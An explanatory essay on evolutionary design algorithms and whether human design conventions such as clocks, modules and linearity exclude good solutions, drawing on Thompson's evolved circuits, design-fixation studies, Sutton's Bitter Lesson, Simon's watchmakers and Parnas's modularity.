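# Evolutionary design and the limits of human design assumptions

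## How evolutionary search produces a design

Evolutionary design produces designs by automated trial and error. A computer program called an evolutionary algorithm holds a collection of candidate designs, changes them at random, measures how well each one does the required job, and builds the next round from the better ones. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, traces the best-known version to John Holland, who first described it in the 1960s and developed it with his students at the University of Michigan. Engineers have since used evolutionary algorithms to design circuits, spacecraft antennas, robot controllers and computer programs.

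Human engineers usually keep a complex system predictable by following design conventions. A digital chip has a clock, a regular pulse that sets when its parts may change state. Its designers divide it into blocks and work on them one at a time. Amplifier designers keep the circuit in the range where output stays proportional to input. An evolutionary algorithm needs a way to write down candidate designs and a way to score them, but it doesn't need any of these conventions to run.

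### Writing a design down and scoring it

A candidate's genotype is the data that specify it, and the encoding is the rule that turns those data into a design. In Mitchell's example, a robot must get through a maze. Two bits stand for each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits specifies a route of 100 moves.

The design space is the set of all designs that an encoding can express, and it grows quickly as the encoding gets longer. A string of L bits has 2^L possible settings, so ten bits give 1,024. For 400 bits, the number is about the effective size of the space of chess board configurations, a comparison that Whitley (1994) borrows in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*. That is far too many for any computer to go through one by one.

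*Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (Sekanina, 2021) describes one common encoding for circuits, a grid of nodes that each perform a small logic function. The genotype lists each node's function and the sources of its inputs, followed by the nodes that supply the circuit's outputs. A ten-by-ten grid of two-input nodes with a single output needs 301 integers. The basic version of this encoding forbids feedback, so the search can't produce a circuit in which a signal loops back to its own source, however well that circuit might have worked. The encoding therefore constrains even "unconstrained evolution", which means a search without the structural and timing rules of conventional design.

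The fitness function is the measurement that gives each candidate its score. For the maze, it could be the robot's final distance from the exit, with a smaller distance earning a higher score. According to *Evolutionary Computing*, this function is very often the only information the algorithm has about the problem. A requirement that nobody wrote into the score or the encoding therefore has no effect on the search. Eiben and Smith point out in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* that biologists observe fitness after the fact, by seeing which organisms survived and reproduced, whereas an engineer has to define it in advance.

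### One generation by hand

A toy circuit with six switches, each open (0) or closed (1), has 64 possible designs. The algorithm starts with four random designs and tests them. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Genotype | Score | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101100 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 010110 | 6 | 30% |
| C | 000111 | 4 | 20% |
| D | 110001 | 2 | 10% |

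The first step is selection. In the simplest scheme, the algorithm draws parents at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to its score, and can draw the same candidate more than once. On average, four draws will pick A 1.6 times and D 0.4 times. Suppose the draws pick A, B, A and C.

The next step, crossover, cuts two parents at the same point and swaps their tails. Cutting A and B after the third bit (101|100 and 010|110) gives 101110 and 010100. Cutting A and C after the second bit (10|1100 and 00|0111) gives 100111 and 001100.

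Mutation then flips each bit with a small probability. Suppose it flips only one of the 24 bits, the last one in the fourth child, which becomes 001101. The children replace their parents, and the algorithm tests them.

| Child | Parents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 101110 | A and B | 11 |
| 010100 | A and B | 3 |
| 100111 | A and C | 7 |
| 001101 | A and C, one mutation | 5 |

The average score has risen from 5 to 6.5 and the best from 8 to 11, though one child scores lower than both of its parents. The procedure never used a theory of why 101110 works or any information about what the individual switches do. According to Mitchell, a typical run repeats the cycle for 50 to 500 generations or more, and two runs with different random numbers will generally differ in detail.

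Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, recommend one of many variations, which is to select by rank instead of raw score. The top candidate then has the same expected number of offspring whether it is far ahead or barely ahead. Their suggested rule gives the top candidate twice the average, with the number falling in a straight line towards zero for lower ranks. Under this rule, A would get 2 places among the parents on average, B about 1.3, C about 0.7 and D none.

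### Landscapes, local optima and neutral mutations

In 1932 the biologist Sewall Wright compared the possible combinations of genes to a physical landscape. As Dietrich and Skipper describe it, peaks stand for combinations of high adaptive value, valleys stand for those of low value, and selection helps determine how a population moves across the surface. The same picture applies to design, where each genotype is a place on the landscape, its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away, and its height is its score.

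A local optimum is a peak that is not the highest one. Suppose that every string one flip away from 101110 scores less than 11. A search that made single flips and accepted only improvements would stop there, even though 010001, which differs in all six positions, might score 20. Candidate D, the worst of the first four, was one flip away from 010001 but left no offspring. Evolutionary algorithms have some protection against getting stuck because they keep several candidates at once, including some poor ones, and can make larger jumps by crossover, but they are not guaranteed to find the highest peak. Eiben and Smith prefer to call these algorithms "approximizers", because we may not know whether a good evolved solution is the best possible one.

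How much mutation to allow is a real trade-off. With too little, the population sits on its hill. With too much, random damage spreads faster than selection can remove it and the population loses the hill altogether. Thompson and colleagues take a formula for the limit from Eigen and Schuster's work on evolving molecules:

m = ln σ / l

Here m is the highest tolerable mutation rate per position, l is the length of the genotype, and σ is the factor by which selection favours the best genotype over the average of the rest. For σ between 2 and 20, the limit is roughly 0.7 to 3 mutations per genotype, whatever its length. Mitchell's illustrative rate of 0.001 per bit would give a 100-bit genotype one mutation in every ten copies, well below the limit. The formula is only a guide, because it assumes an infinite population that reproduces without crossover. Thompson and colleagues suggest between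 one and five mutations per genotype.

Neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged, can let a population escape a local optimum without getting worse first. Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with a genotype of two bits that scores 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. No single flip from 00 raises the score, but a flip to 01 keeps it at 0, so a candidate with that mutation can survive, and one more flip then reaches 11. Without the neutral step, both bits would have to flip in the same copy, which would happen only once in ten thousand copies if each bit had a one per cent chance of flipping.

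Neutral changes can also occur in parts of the genotype that currently have no effect. In the grid encoding for circuits, some nodes may be connected to nothing, and mutations can rewrite such a node many times before another mutation connects it. The same happens in biology, where a huge number of amino acid sequences can fold into one protein structure. *Evolvability of programmable hardware*, a study of whether circuits can share this property, describes these sequences as vast connected networks with many new structures close by. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a search is much less likely to get stuck in a space of many dimensions than a picture of hills in three dimensions suggests. How much less likely depends on the problem and the encoding.

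### Linearity, modularity and emergent properties

A system is linear if the effect of several changes together is the sum of their separate effects. In symbols, for any inputs x and y and any numbers a and b,

f(ax + by) = af(x) + bf(y)

In a shop with fixed prices, two of one basket and three of another cost twice the first basket's bill plus three times the second's. This rule fails in a shop that gives away every third item, because the price of one item depends on what else is in the basket.

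The two-bit genotype above breaks it too. Turning on either bit alone adds nothing, but turning on both adds 1. Whitley notes that most users of genetic algorithms have problems of this kind, in which the best value of one variable depends on the others. Researchers in the field call such interactions epistasis, a term borrowed from genetics.

Modularity is the division of a system into parts that interact little, and only through defined connections. A toaster and a lamp, for example, are connected only through the household wiring, so the owner can replace the toaster without knowing how the lamp works. Divide and conquer, which Thompson and colleagues call the main heuristic of human design, depends on modularity because an engineer can work on one part alone only if the others barely affect it.

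Linearity and modularity are separate properties. The logic gates in a computer chip are strongly nonlinear (the two-bit example is an AND gate), yet chips are among the most modular things people build.

An emergent property is a behaviour of a whole system that comes from interactions among its parts rather than from any single part. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards or stands still. In engineering, the word doesn't imply anything mysterious, because someone who knew all the parts and connections might well predict the behaviour. Conventional systems also have emergent properties, both wanted and unwanted.

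### Testing on hardware or in simulation

Evolutionary search spends most of its time scoring candidates. According to *Evolutionary Computing*, fitness evaluation takes up 99 per cent of the computation in most real-world problems. Whitley calculates that if one evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 of them take more than a year, and that is enough for only about 50 generations of 200 candidates.

The engineer can score candidates in a simulation or on physical hardware. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, calls evolution intrinsic when every score is a measurement of a circuit physically set up on a reconfigurable chip. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip on which configuration data sets the cells and connections. His work at the University of Sussex produced a circuit that told two audio tones apart. Physical scoring has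 also been used outside electronics. Eiben and Smith mention a project that evolved control strategies for container cranes and scored them on a physical crane.

Simulation can be faster than real time, and a bad candidate damages nothing. But the search can exploit only the physics that somebody put into the simulator. Thompson and colleagues add that simulation is not always faster than physical testing, since detailed semiconductor physics may take too much computation and, for a robot that steers by sight, testing in a real room can be quicker than simulating what the robot would see. Physical tests are noisy, so the same design may score differently on two occasions and the top-scoring design may have led only by chance. They also tie the result to the hardware and conditions used in the test. A simulated design faces the reality gap, the difference between how it behaves in the simulator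 and how it behaves once built.

### Gradients, rewards and populations

Evolution is one of several automated methods that can arrive at designs no engineer would have drawn. Another is inverse design, which starts from the wanted behaviour and computes a structure that produces it, often by following gradients. A gradient gives the change in score that would result from a small change in each adjustable quantity, and the program uses it to adjust all of them at once in the direction of improvement. For a design with a thousand adjustable quantities, this provides much more information per step than testing a mutated candidate, which yields only a score for one random combination of changes. However, the score has to vary smoothly with the design, so for something like a switch that is either open or closed, the engineer has to find a smooth stand-in. Other kinds of inverse design train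 a model on many structures and their measured behaviour, and use the model to propose new ones.

Sekanina writes that evolutionary algorithms, unlike gradient methods, assume only that the objective can be evaluated. Whether this generality makes them slower depends on the problem. Eiben and Smith report a comparison by Posik, Huyer and Pal on synthetic problems where programs could estimate gradients only by sampling. Mathematical programming methods did better when few evaluations were allowed, but evolutionary methods overtook them when more were allowed. Bäck and colleagues, drawing on industrial experience, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about evolution strategies, one family of evolutionary algorithms, which they considered best suited to tasks that allow very few evaluations.

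Reinforcement learning improves a policy, the rule by which a program chooses actions, whereas an evolutionary algorithm improves a population of designs. The program builds a design through a series of actions, such as placing the components of a chip one after another, then receives a reward for the result and uses it to adjust the policy. Engineers also combine the methods, for instance by using local search to refine each evolved candidate or, more recently, by having a language model propose the variations.

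Any of these methods can produce designs that depart from human templates, but none does so automatically. If the encoding describes a wing by its span and number of ribs, every method will return a wing with ribs.

### Two disputes

Engineers and researchers disagree about the implications of this freedom. One dispute is whether conventions such as clocks, modules and linear operating ranges keep designers from better solutions or make complex design possible. The other is whether anyone should deploy an opaque system that passes its tests, meaning one whose behaviour people can measure but whose workings nobody can fully explain.

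## The case that design conventions exclude good solutions

According to Thompson, designing a chip by solving the physics of the whole thing at once would take a set of coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon, and the designer would have to consider all of them at every stage. Each equation in a coupled set depends on the solutions of the others, so the designer can't finish one and put it aside. Designers therefore break the system into parts that they can understand separately. They restrict how the parts interact so that they can understand the interactions too, then repeat both steps at the next level up. For example, they combine transistors into gates and gates into adders, which they then use in processors.

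Thompson and colleagues think this method has a hidden drawback. The restrictions that keep the designer's simplified model true also exclude any circuit that would break the model, even if the circuit would work. An algorithm that tests physical circuits doesn't rely on that model, so it can try those circuits as well.

Sorting a circuit's parts into modules can exclude almost all of its possible wiring plans. Suppose a circuit has 100 parts and any part may send a signal to any other, which allows 9,900 one-way links. If a designer sorts the parts into ten modules of ten and allows only one link in each direction between any two modules, with its endpoints fixed in advance, 990 possible links remain. Each link can be present or absent, so the number of possible wiring plans falls from 2^9,900 to 2^990.

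Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) present this view as a set of hypotheses in *Explorations in design space*. One is that conventional methods work within constrained regions of the design space and never consider most of it. Another is that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the rest, where better designs may exist. The count above of 2^9,900 possible wiring plans makes the first hypothesis plausible, but it doesn't support the second, because almost all of those plans are useless.

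People outside electronics hold the same view. Funes's *Nouvelle AI* cites Harvey's claim that human cognition cannot design complex systems as a whole. Funes evolved Lego structures that looked alien. *Surprise in Design*, also by Funes, attributes their appearance to a search that obeyed the rules of physics but was less bound by the rules of design, which people made up.

### What each convention removes

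A digital designer treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. A physical transistor passes through intermediate voltages as it switches, and a clock keeps these from affecting the result by making each part of the circuit wait until its neighbours have settled. The circuit therefore can't use the exact arrival time of a signal. If the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, a pulse that arrives 3 nanoseconds after a tick has the same effect as one that arrives 7 nanoseconds after it. Thompson and colleagues regard time as a resource that clocked design wastes.

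The same concern leads designers to restrict feedback. If an engineer wires the output of an idealised NOT gate back to its own input, the gate never settles, because a 0 produces a 1 and a 1 produces a 0. With a delay of 5 nanoseconds, it flips every 5 nanoseconds while it has power. Digital designers normally allow loops only where a clock or some local signal controls when the feedback takes effect, which excludes circuits that keep time by letting signals circulate freely.

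Thompson and colleagues tested what free loops can do in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a random delay between 1 and 5 nanoseconds. The goal was to produce a 1 kHz square wave without a clock or slow components. The best circuit in the first random population oscillated at about 18 MHz. Forty generations later, the best one produced spikes at about 4 kHz, roughly 4,500 times slower. It worked by beating, the effect that makes two nearly identical musical notes throb slowly when played together. A partitioning program found no significant modules in the circuit.

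This is a fair demonstration that useful behaviour exists outside the rules, but an engineer with a clock could easily get a 1 kHz wave by counting ticks. The evolved circuit never produced a square wave, and when the researchers gave the gates new random delays, it did no better than a random circuit.

*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) illustrates the point about modules with a loudspeaker filter that John Koza evolved. The filter has to send low notes to the woofer and high notes to the tweeter. Engineers conventionally build it as two independent filters, one for each speaker, but Koza's version has numerous connections between the two halves. A designer who began by separating the halves would never have drawn it. Layzell uses the example to show that evolution does not need to split the circuit into independent parts. This is a weaker claim than saying the evolved filter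 works better, and Koza had only simulated it.

Operation in a linear range removes something else. A linear circuit that receives two steady tones can make them louder, quieter or later, but it can't produce a third. A circuit that multiplies signals can, because of the identity

2 cos(a) cos(b) = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

Multiplying tones of 1,000 and 1,010 Hz produces tones at 10 and 2,010 Hz. Radio engineers do this in a mixer, a block they keep separate from the linear stages. This convention allows nonlinearity in a few known places but excludes circuits that use it throughout.

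Thompson and colleagues also point to Carver Mead's analogue chips, including a "silicon retina", in which most transistors operate below the voltage at which a digital designer would consider them switched on. They take Mead's success as a sign that good designs exist outside the digital rules. It is also a sign that a skilled designer can abandon a convention without using evolutionary methods.

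### Two changes that only work together

An engineer trying to improve a hypothetical delivery drone can add a larger battery, stronger motors, both, or neither. The larger battery alone is too heavy for the old motors, and the stronger motors alone drain the old battery.

| Larger battery | Stronger motors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 9 |

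Each change on its own lowers the score by 1. If the effects simply added up, the drone with both changes would score

5 + (4 − 5) + (4 − 5) = 3

The drone with both changes scores 9. The 6 points that the separate effects don't explain come from the interaction between the changes, which testing either one alone could not have revealed. An engineer who tests one change at a time will reject both the battery and the motors and keep the worse drone.

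A competent drone engineer would expect this interaction and test the two together. So the case for unconstrained evolution depends on interactions that designers don't foresee or that their conventions rule out.

Testing every combination is also impractical. With ten two-way choices, an engineer needs 11 tests to try the original and each single change, 56 to include every pair of changes, and 1,024 to cover every combination. The genotype in Thompson's tone experiment had 1,800 bits, which makes about 1.6 million pairs. At five seconds per test, the pairs alone would have taken about three months.

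### How evolution gets past the same obstacle

An evolutionary algorithm can fail on the drone in the same way, even though it isn't built on the assumption that effects add up. If it makes one mutation at a time and rejects any that lowers the score, it gets stuck at the original drone, which is a local optimum because both available mutations lower the score to 4. The advantage that supporters claim for evolution must therefore come from how it differs from this simple version.

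The most direct way is for both mutations to happen in the same copy. Thompson's mutation rate was 0.0015 per bit, so a given pair of bits flips together with probability

0.0015 × 0.0015 = 0.00000225

or about 2 times in a million offspring. His population produced 49 new candidates per generation, so the average wait for one particular pair would be around 9,000 generations, and he ran the experiment for 5,000. When the pair did flip, an average of 2.7 other bits would flip along with it, and some of those could spoil the result.

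A double mutation is much more likely to produce a useful combination if many different pairs would work. At this rate, an average child has 3.6 flipped pairs, because there are 1.6 million possible pairs. If 1,000 of the possible pairs were useful, about one child in 440 would have a useful one.

A varied population offers a slower route that succeeds more often, because it keeps some candidates that are worse than the best. Suppose nearly every candidate scores 5 and selection is proportional to score. A drone with only the larger battery scores 4, so it leaves 0.8 offspring on average. Its line eventually dies out, but only after producing about four descendants in total (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on), each of which could pick up the stronger motors. In a million offspring, about 3,000 will newly acquire one of the two changes. About 18 of their roughly 12,000 descendants will get the other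 change, eight times as many as the direct route yields.

The drawback is that the search runs about 15,000 tests on drones worse than the one it already has. The method also quickly becomes less effective as the dip gets deeper. If either change alone scored 1 instead of 4, the same calculation would give about one success in a million offspring.

Crossover can help too. If one candidate has only the battery and another has only the motors, a cut between the two positions gives a child with both. Thompson and colleagues describe this as a way to combine mutations that arose in separate lines, which asexual copying can't do. But both poor drones have to be in the population at the same time, and swapping sections changes little once the population's members are nearly identical. To address this, they give each candidate a place on an imaginary grid and let it mate only with those nearby.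 Small neighbourhoods can then drift in different directions, while an improvement in one still spreads to all.

A neutral path avoids the dip altogether. Suppose the genotype has a third bit that decides whether the drone uses the new parts at all. While that bit is off, the settings for the battery and motors have no effect, and the search can go through these four designs:

| Battery, motors, use new parts | Score |
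|---|---|
| 000 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 110 | 5 |
| 111 | 9 |

Every step is a single mutation, and none lowers the score. Once random drift has scrambled the first two bits, about a quarter of the copies will have both on, and flipping the third will complete the design in roughly 375 of every million offspring. However, the drift is unguided and takes hundreds of generations. It also depends on an encoding with bits that can change without lowering the score.

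The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work* describes a minimal model whose progress depends on neutral mutations in the same way. The model mutates simple rules that generate patterns and selects for patterns that last longer.

### Experiments on human designers

Supporters of unconstrained evolution claim that human habits steer designers away from good solutions, so faster computers for testing combinations would not be enough to help them. The best-known experiments on such habits concern design fixation. According to *Where next for fixation* (2017), Jansson and Smith used this term in 1991 for a "blind adherence" to certain ideas that limits what a designer comes up with.

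Jansson and Smith asked student designers, working individually, to solve problems such as designing a measuring cup for blind people, a disposable spill-proof coffee cup and a bicycle rack for a car. The rack had to be easy to mount, fit all bikes and cars, and damage neither. The catalogue entry *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack* lists 60 minutes for this task. Some of the students also received a picture of an existing solution. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, these students used features like those in the picture more often than a control group that saw only the problem. *Idea fixation in design* reports that they even copied features that were explicitly badly designed.

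Experts fixate on examples too. *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, by Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, describes a 2008 workshop experiment on academics, most of whom taught or studied engineering design. The participants had to invent devices for shelling peanuts in places such as Haiti and West Africa, with a prize for the most solutions. Nine people saw only the problem. Twelve also saw a poor example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells and left them mixed with the nuts. Ten saw the problem, the example and some help, including analogies and a list of other energy sources.

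The people who saw only the example produced fewer ideas than the control group (p < 0.02), used a larger share of the example's eight features (p = 0.02), and relied more on petrol engines. The evidence on the number of ideas is a little fragile, because a standard test across all three groups gave p = 0.04 but a test with weaker assumptions about the data gave 0.06. The extra help seemed to reduce the copying, though with groups this small the difference in features used reached only p = 0.08. Participants were only partly aware that the example had influenced them.

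Later work suggests that seeing examples can help designers as well as restrict them. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration*, pooled 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories and copied more from the examples, but also had more novel ideas. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, proposed that some kinds of example restrict people while others stimulate them. A little teaching about fixation may also reduce it. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, worked with 12 teams of master's students and found less fixation in teams that had learned about it beforehand (p = 0.025).

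These experiments show designers copying examples, which is different from assuming linearity. A designer may copy a petrol-powered press while understanding how its parts interact, or may wrongly add up effects that interact without ever having seen an example. Fixation supports the general idea that designers search a small part of the design space, but it is not evidence on whether clocks or modules keep them there.

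Some experiments test linear thinking more directly. Larrick and Soll (2008), in *The MPG Illusion*, asked college students to rank car replacements by their benefit. Most went by the difference in miles per gallon, as if fuel savings rose linearly with it. In fact, over 100 miles, going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 5 gallons, while going from 25 to 50 saves only 2. But the problem involved one quantity and no design work, so it is only loosely comparable to an engineer overlooking an interaction between two parts.

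The drone doesn't show how often physical systems behave this way. *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) analysed 113 data sets from published experiments that had varied several factors together. Single factors tended to have larger effects than interactions between two factors. When the separate changes raised the measured response, most of the sizeable interactions added to the gains, so engineers who add up separate effects will often choose well. But the experiments mostly studied systems that people had designed and factors that people had thought worth varying. If designers deliberately keep interactions weak, experiments on their products will find weak interactions, and these results can't show what happens in the kinds of design they avoid.

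### Sutton's argument about machine learning

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a parallel claim about artificial intelligence in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later limits progress. General methods that can use more and more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake these programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, massive search outperformed methods based on human understanding of the game.

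Sutton's argument closely resembles Thompson's. Both men say that structure which helps people think about a problem can hinder a machine that solves it differently. However, Sutton's claim is about what happens over decades as computation gets cheaper, so he could accept that built-in knowledge is the better choice for someone with a fixed budget this year. He also had a historical record to draw on, in which systems that relied on built-in knowledge competed at the same tasks with systems that relied on computation.

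The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He objected that the successful systems still contained plenty of human design, but in different places. People had chosen the structure of convolutional networks, then the standard method for recognising images, so that the networks would treat an object similarly wherever it appeared in the picture. In his account, this well-chosen constraint helped computation succeed. People had also assembled and labelled the training images.

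A later paper, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, bears on Brooks's own example. Dosovitskiy et al. (2020) trained networks that lacked most of the convolutional structure. With about 1.3 million training images, these did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. When first trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the convolutional ones. The human constraint helped when data was scarce and became unnecessary when there was enough. If circuits behave the same way, design conventions should help most when engineers can run only a few tests, and Thompson's argument should get stronger as they can run more.

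Large language models have since made the lesson harder to apply. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn largely from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that they are therefore also a way of building in human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Someone else could just as well count them as a success for general methods, so we can't tell in advance from the essay's thesis whether a new system will count as evidence for general methods or for human knowledge.

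### Whether a larger space is harder to search

An obvious objection to unconstrained evolution is that removing rules makes the search bigger without making it easier. Engineers who follow conventions stay within a small region where good designs are known to exist. There may be better designs outside it, but there are vastly more bad ones, and an algorithm could run for years without finding anything useful. Critics can also cite Herbert Simon's defence of modules and the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no search method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems.

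Supporters reply that the size of a space is a bad guide to how hard it is to search. An algorithm that improves designs by small changes needs a chain of small improvements or neutral steps, and a larger space may contain more such chains. Adding a third bit to the drone's genotype doubled the number of possible designs from four to eight, but it also opened a path to the best design where the smaller space had none. Conventional designs may be especially poor starting points, because engineers work from the top down and have no reason to choose structures that can be improved gradually. Thompson, quoted by Layzell, warns that borrowed design knowledge could steer evolution "in ways incompatible with the nature of the evolutionary process".

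Thompson met a version of this problem with his tone circuit. His early attempts failed when he checked only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between digital 0 and 1. He succeeded with a score based on average voltage, which detected very small improvements. The digital convention, applied here to the scoring rather than the circuit, had hidden the steps that the search needed.

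The example of the drone with a third bit shows only that a larger space can be easier to search. A different extra bit might just as well have added dead ends. Finding out which is more common requires running the same search with and without a convention. Thompson and colleagues did this on a small scale for the clock.

An evolved controller drove a two-wheeled robot that had to stay away from the walls of a small rectangular arena. The robot had two sonars, one pointing left and one right. A conventional design would use timers to measure the echoes, a central controller to choose the speeds, and further circuits to turn those speeds into pulses for the motors. The evolved controller had none of these, only 32 bits of memory and a few components for storing signals. The genotype set the contents of the memory, the speed of the clock and, for each signal, whether it had to wait for the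 clock.

Good wall-avoiding behaviour appeared within 35 generations when evolution could determine which signals waited for the clock. When the researchers forced every signal to wait, all three runs failed. When they let no signal wait, all three runs produced recognisable wall-avoiding behaviour, but it was much worse than what evolution had found with a mix.

Three runs of each kind on one tiny controller are weak evidence, and an engineer required to use a clock would also have asked for the timers. Still, this is the relevant comparison, and requiring the clock did exclude the good solutions on this hardware. Banning the clock also made the results worse. One of the successful controllers ran its clock at 9 Hz, about twice the rate of the sonar pulses, and used it for both motor outputs but neither sonar input.

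## The case that complex design needs modules and constraints

Thompson presents decomposition as a method that suits human designers. However, the economist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems form much faster if stable parts come together first, even when nobody is designing them. If he was right, evolutionary algorithms could also benefit from modules.

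### Two watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the assembly he is working on falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora puts together stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies for each watch, but a phone call destroys only the one he is working on.

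Let p be the chance that a call interrupts the placing of any one part, let q be 1 − p, and let E(n) be the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of n parts. To finish, a watchmaker first has to get n − 1 parts together and then take one more step. With probability p, that step fails and he starts again from nothing. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + pE(n)

Since E(0) is 0, this works out to

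E(n) = (q^−n − 1) / p

Stern (2013), in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, gives the same formula. With Simon's value of p = 0.01, Hora needs an average of 10.57 steps for each assembly and about 1,174 for the watch, while Tempus needs about 2,316,000. If both work without stopping at one minute per step, Hora finishes in less than 20 hours and Tempus in nearly four and a half years.

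Tempus takes about 1,970 times as long as Hora to assemble a watch, but Simon estimated about 4,000. He reasoned that Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete, that Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against 5), and that Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each success. Without rounding, his method gives about 3,775. The rest of the difference comes from using 5 parts as the length of Hora's average attempt. Hora loses about five parts when he is interrupted, but nine in ten of his attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so his average attempt takes 9.6 steps. Replacing 5 with 9.6 lowers the estimate to 1,970.

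A factor of two makes no difference to Simon's argument. The rate of interruptions makes a huge one:

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 0.01 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |

Hora's modules cost him 110 extra steps. If calls interrupt fewer than about one part in 4,800, Tempus is the faster of the two.

Simon warned against taking his number seriously as an estimate for biology. He concluded only that the time needed to evolve a complex form depends on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms. An evolutionary algorithm also has an advantage over Tempus because it keeps copies of its unfinished designs, so a bad mutation ruins one copy and leaves the others intact.

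His second example is closer to what such an algorithm does. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total. A good fitness function resembles the clicks because it rewards partial success.

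The clicks help so much because each dial clicks regardless of how the others are set. If a dial clicked only when the other nine were already correct, the clicks would barely help the thief. So an evolutionary search needs a problem in which progress on one part usually survives changes to the others, but the finished design doesn't necessarily need separate modules. This requirement is weaker than the one a human designer imposes, and the neutral paths in the previous section are one way to meet it.

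### Nearly independent parts

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not zero. His example was a building with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it affects the others only through its average temperature.

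This makes the building much easier to understand. If it has 100 rooms of 20 cubicles each, an engineer can follow it with 100 readings instead of 2,000 and can ignore almost all the possible interactions between cubicles.

Simon acknowledged that very few of the systems we can imagine are nearly decomposable. Supporters of unconstrained evolution use much the same fact to show how much of the design space engineers ignore. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are still common in nature because they are the ones that had time to evolve. But he also admitted that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our observation and understanding. We therefore can't tell how rare those systems are from the modules we see.

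### Changing one part without the rest

A second argument for modules concerns what happens after the first version works. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the versions in alphabetical order.

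The first division follows the order of the work, with modules for input, shifting, alphabetising and output, and a fifth to control them. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the rest. For example, only the line-storage module depends on how the text is arranged in memory, and the other modules call it to get characters. Parnas then considered five changes that a programmer might later want to make.

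| Change | Modules affected in the first division | Modules affected in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different input format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop keeping all the lines in main memory | All | 1 |
| Pack the characters differently | All | 1 |
| Store the shifted lines in full instead of an index to them | 3 | 1 |
| Spread the alphabetising over time | At least 2 | 1 |

Both programs are modular, so modules alone don't make a system easy to change. The boundaries have to be in the right places. Parnas advised designers to start by listing the difficult design decisions and those likely to change, then hide each one in its own module.

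A program built on the second division will run more slowly if every request for a character calls another module. Parnas proposed a tool that would insert code directly wherever a module needed it, so the boundaries might disappear from the running program. He pointed out that the two divisions could even produce identical running programs. This is a good answer to part of Thompson's case, because modules in the code people edit needn't exclude any design from the code the machine runs, provided that a tool can translate between them.

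Calcott (2014), in *Engineering and evolvability*, describes Parnas's advice as a shift from designing for what a system does now to designing for how it will change. Software engineers have to do both without knowing which changes are coming. He notes that programmers used to make programs fast by writing in languages close to the processor's instructions, which made the programs fragile and hard to modify. They can now write simpler code and let automatic tools turn it into fast code that is much less readable.

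In *Design Rules* (2000), the economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark put a value on being able to replace modules separately. Suppose a product has four modules, and redesigning each one is equally likely to add 1 to the product's value or subtract 1. If the company has to accept or reject all four redesigns together, it will accept them only when the total is positive, for an average gain of 0.75. If it can keep the successes and discard the failures, it gains an average of 0.5 per module, or 2 in total. Baldwin and Clark's own model uses bell-shaped distributions instead of two equally likely outcomes. In its simplest form, with one redesign per module, splitting a product into j equal modules multiplies the expected gain by the square root of j.

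This calculation assumes that the gains add up, unlike those from the delivery drone's battery and motors. Replacing modules separately is therefore most valuable when the boundaries between them fall where interactions are weak.

### Too many modules and too few

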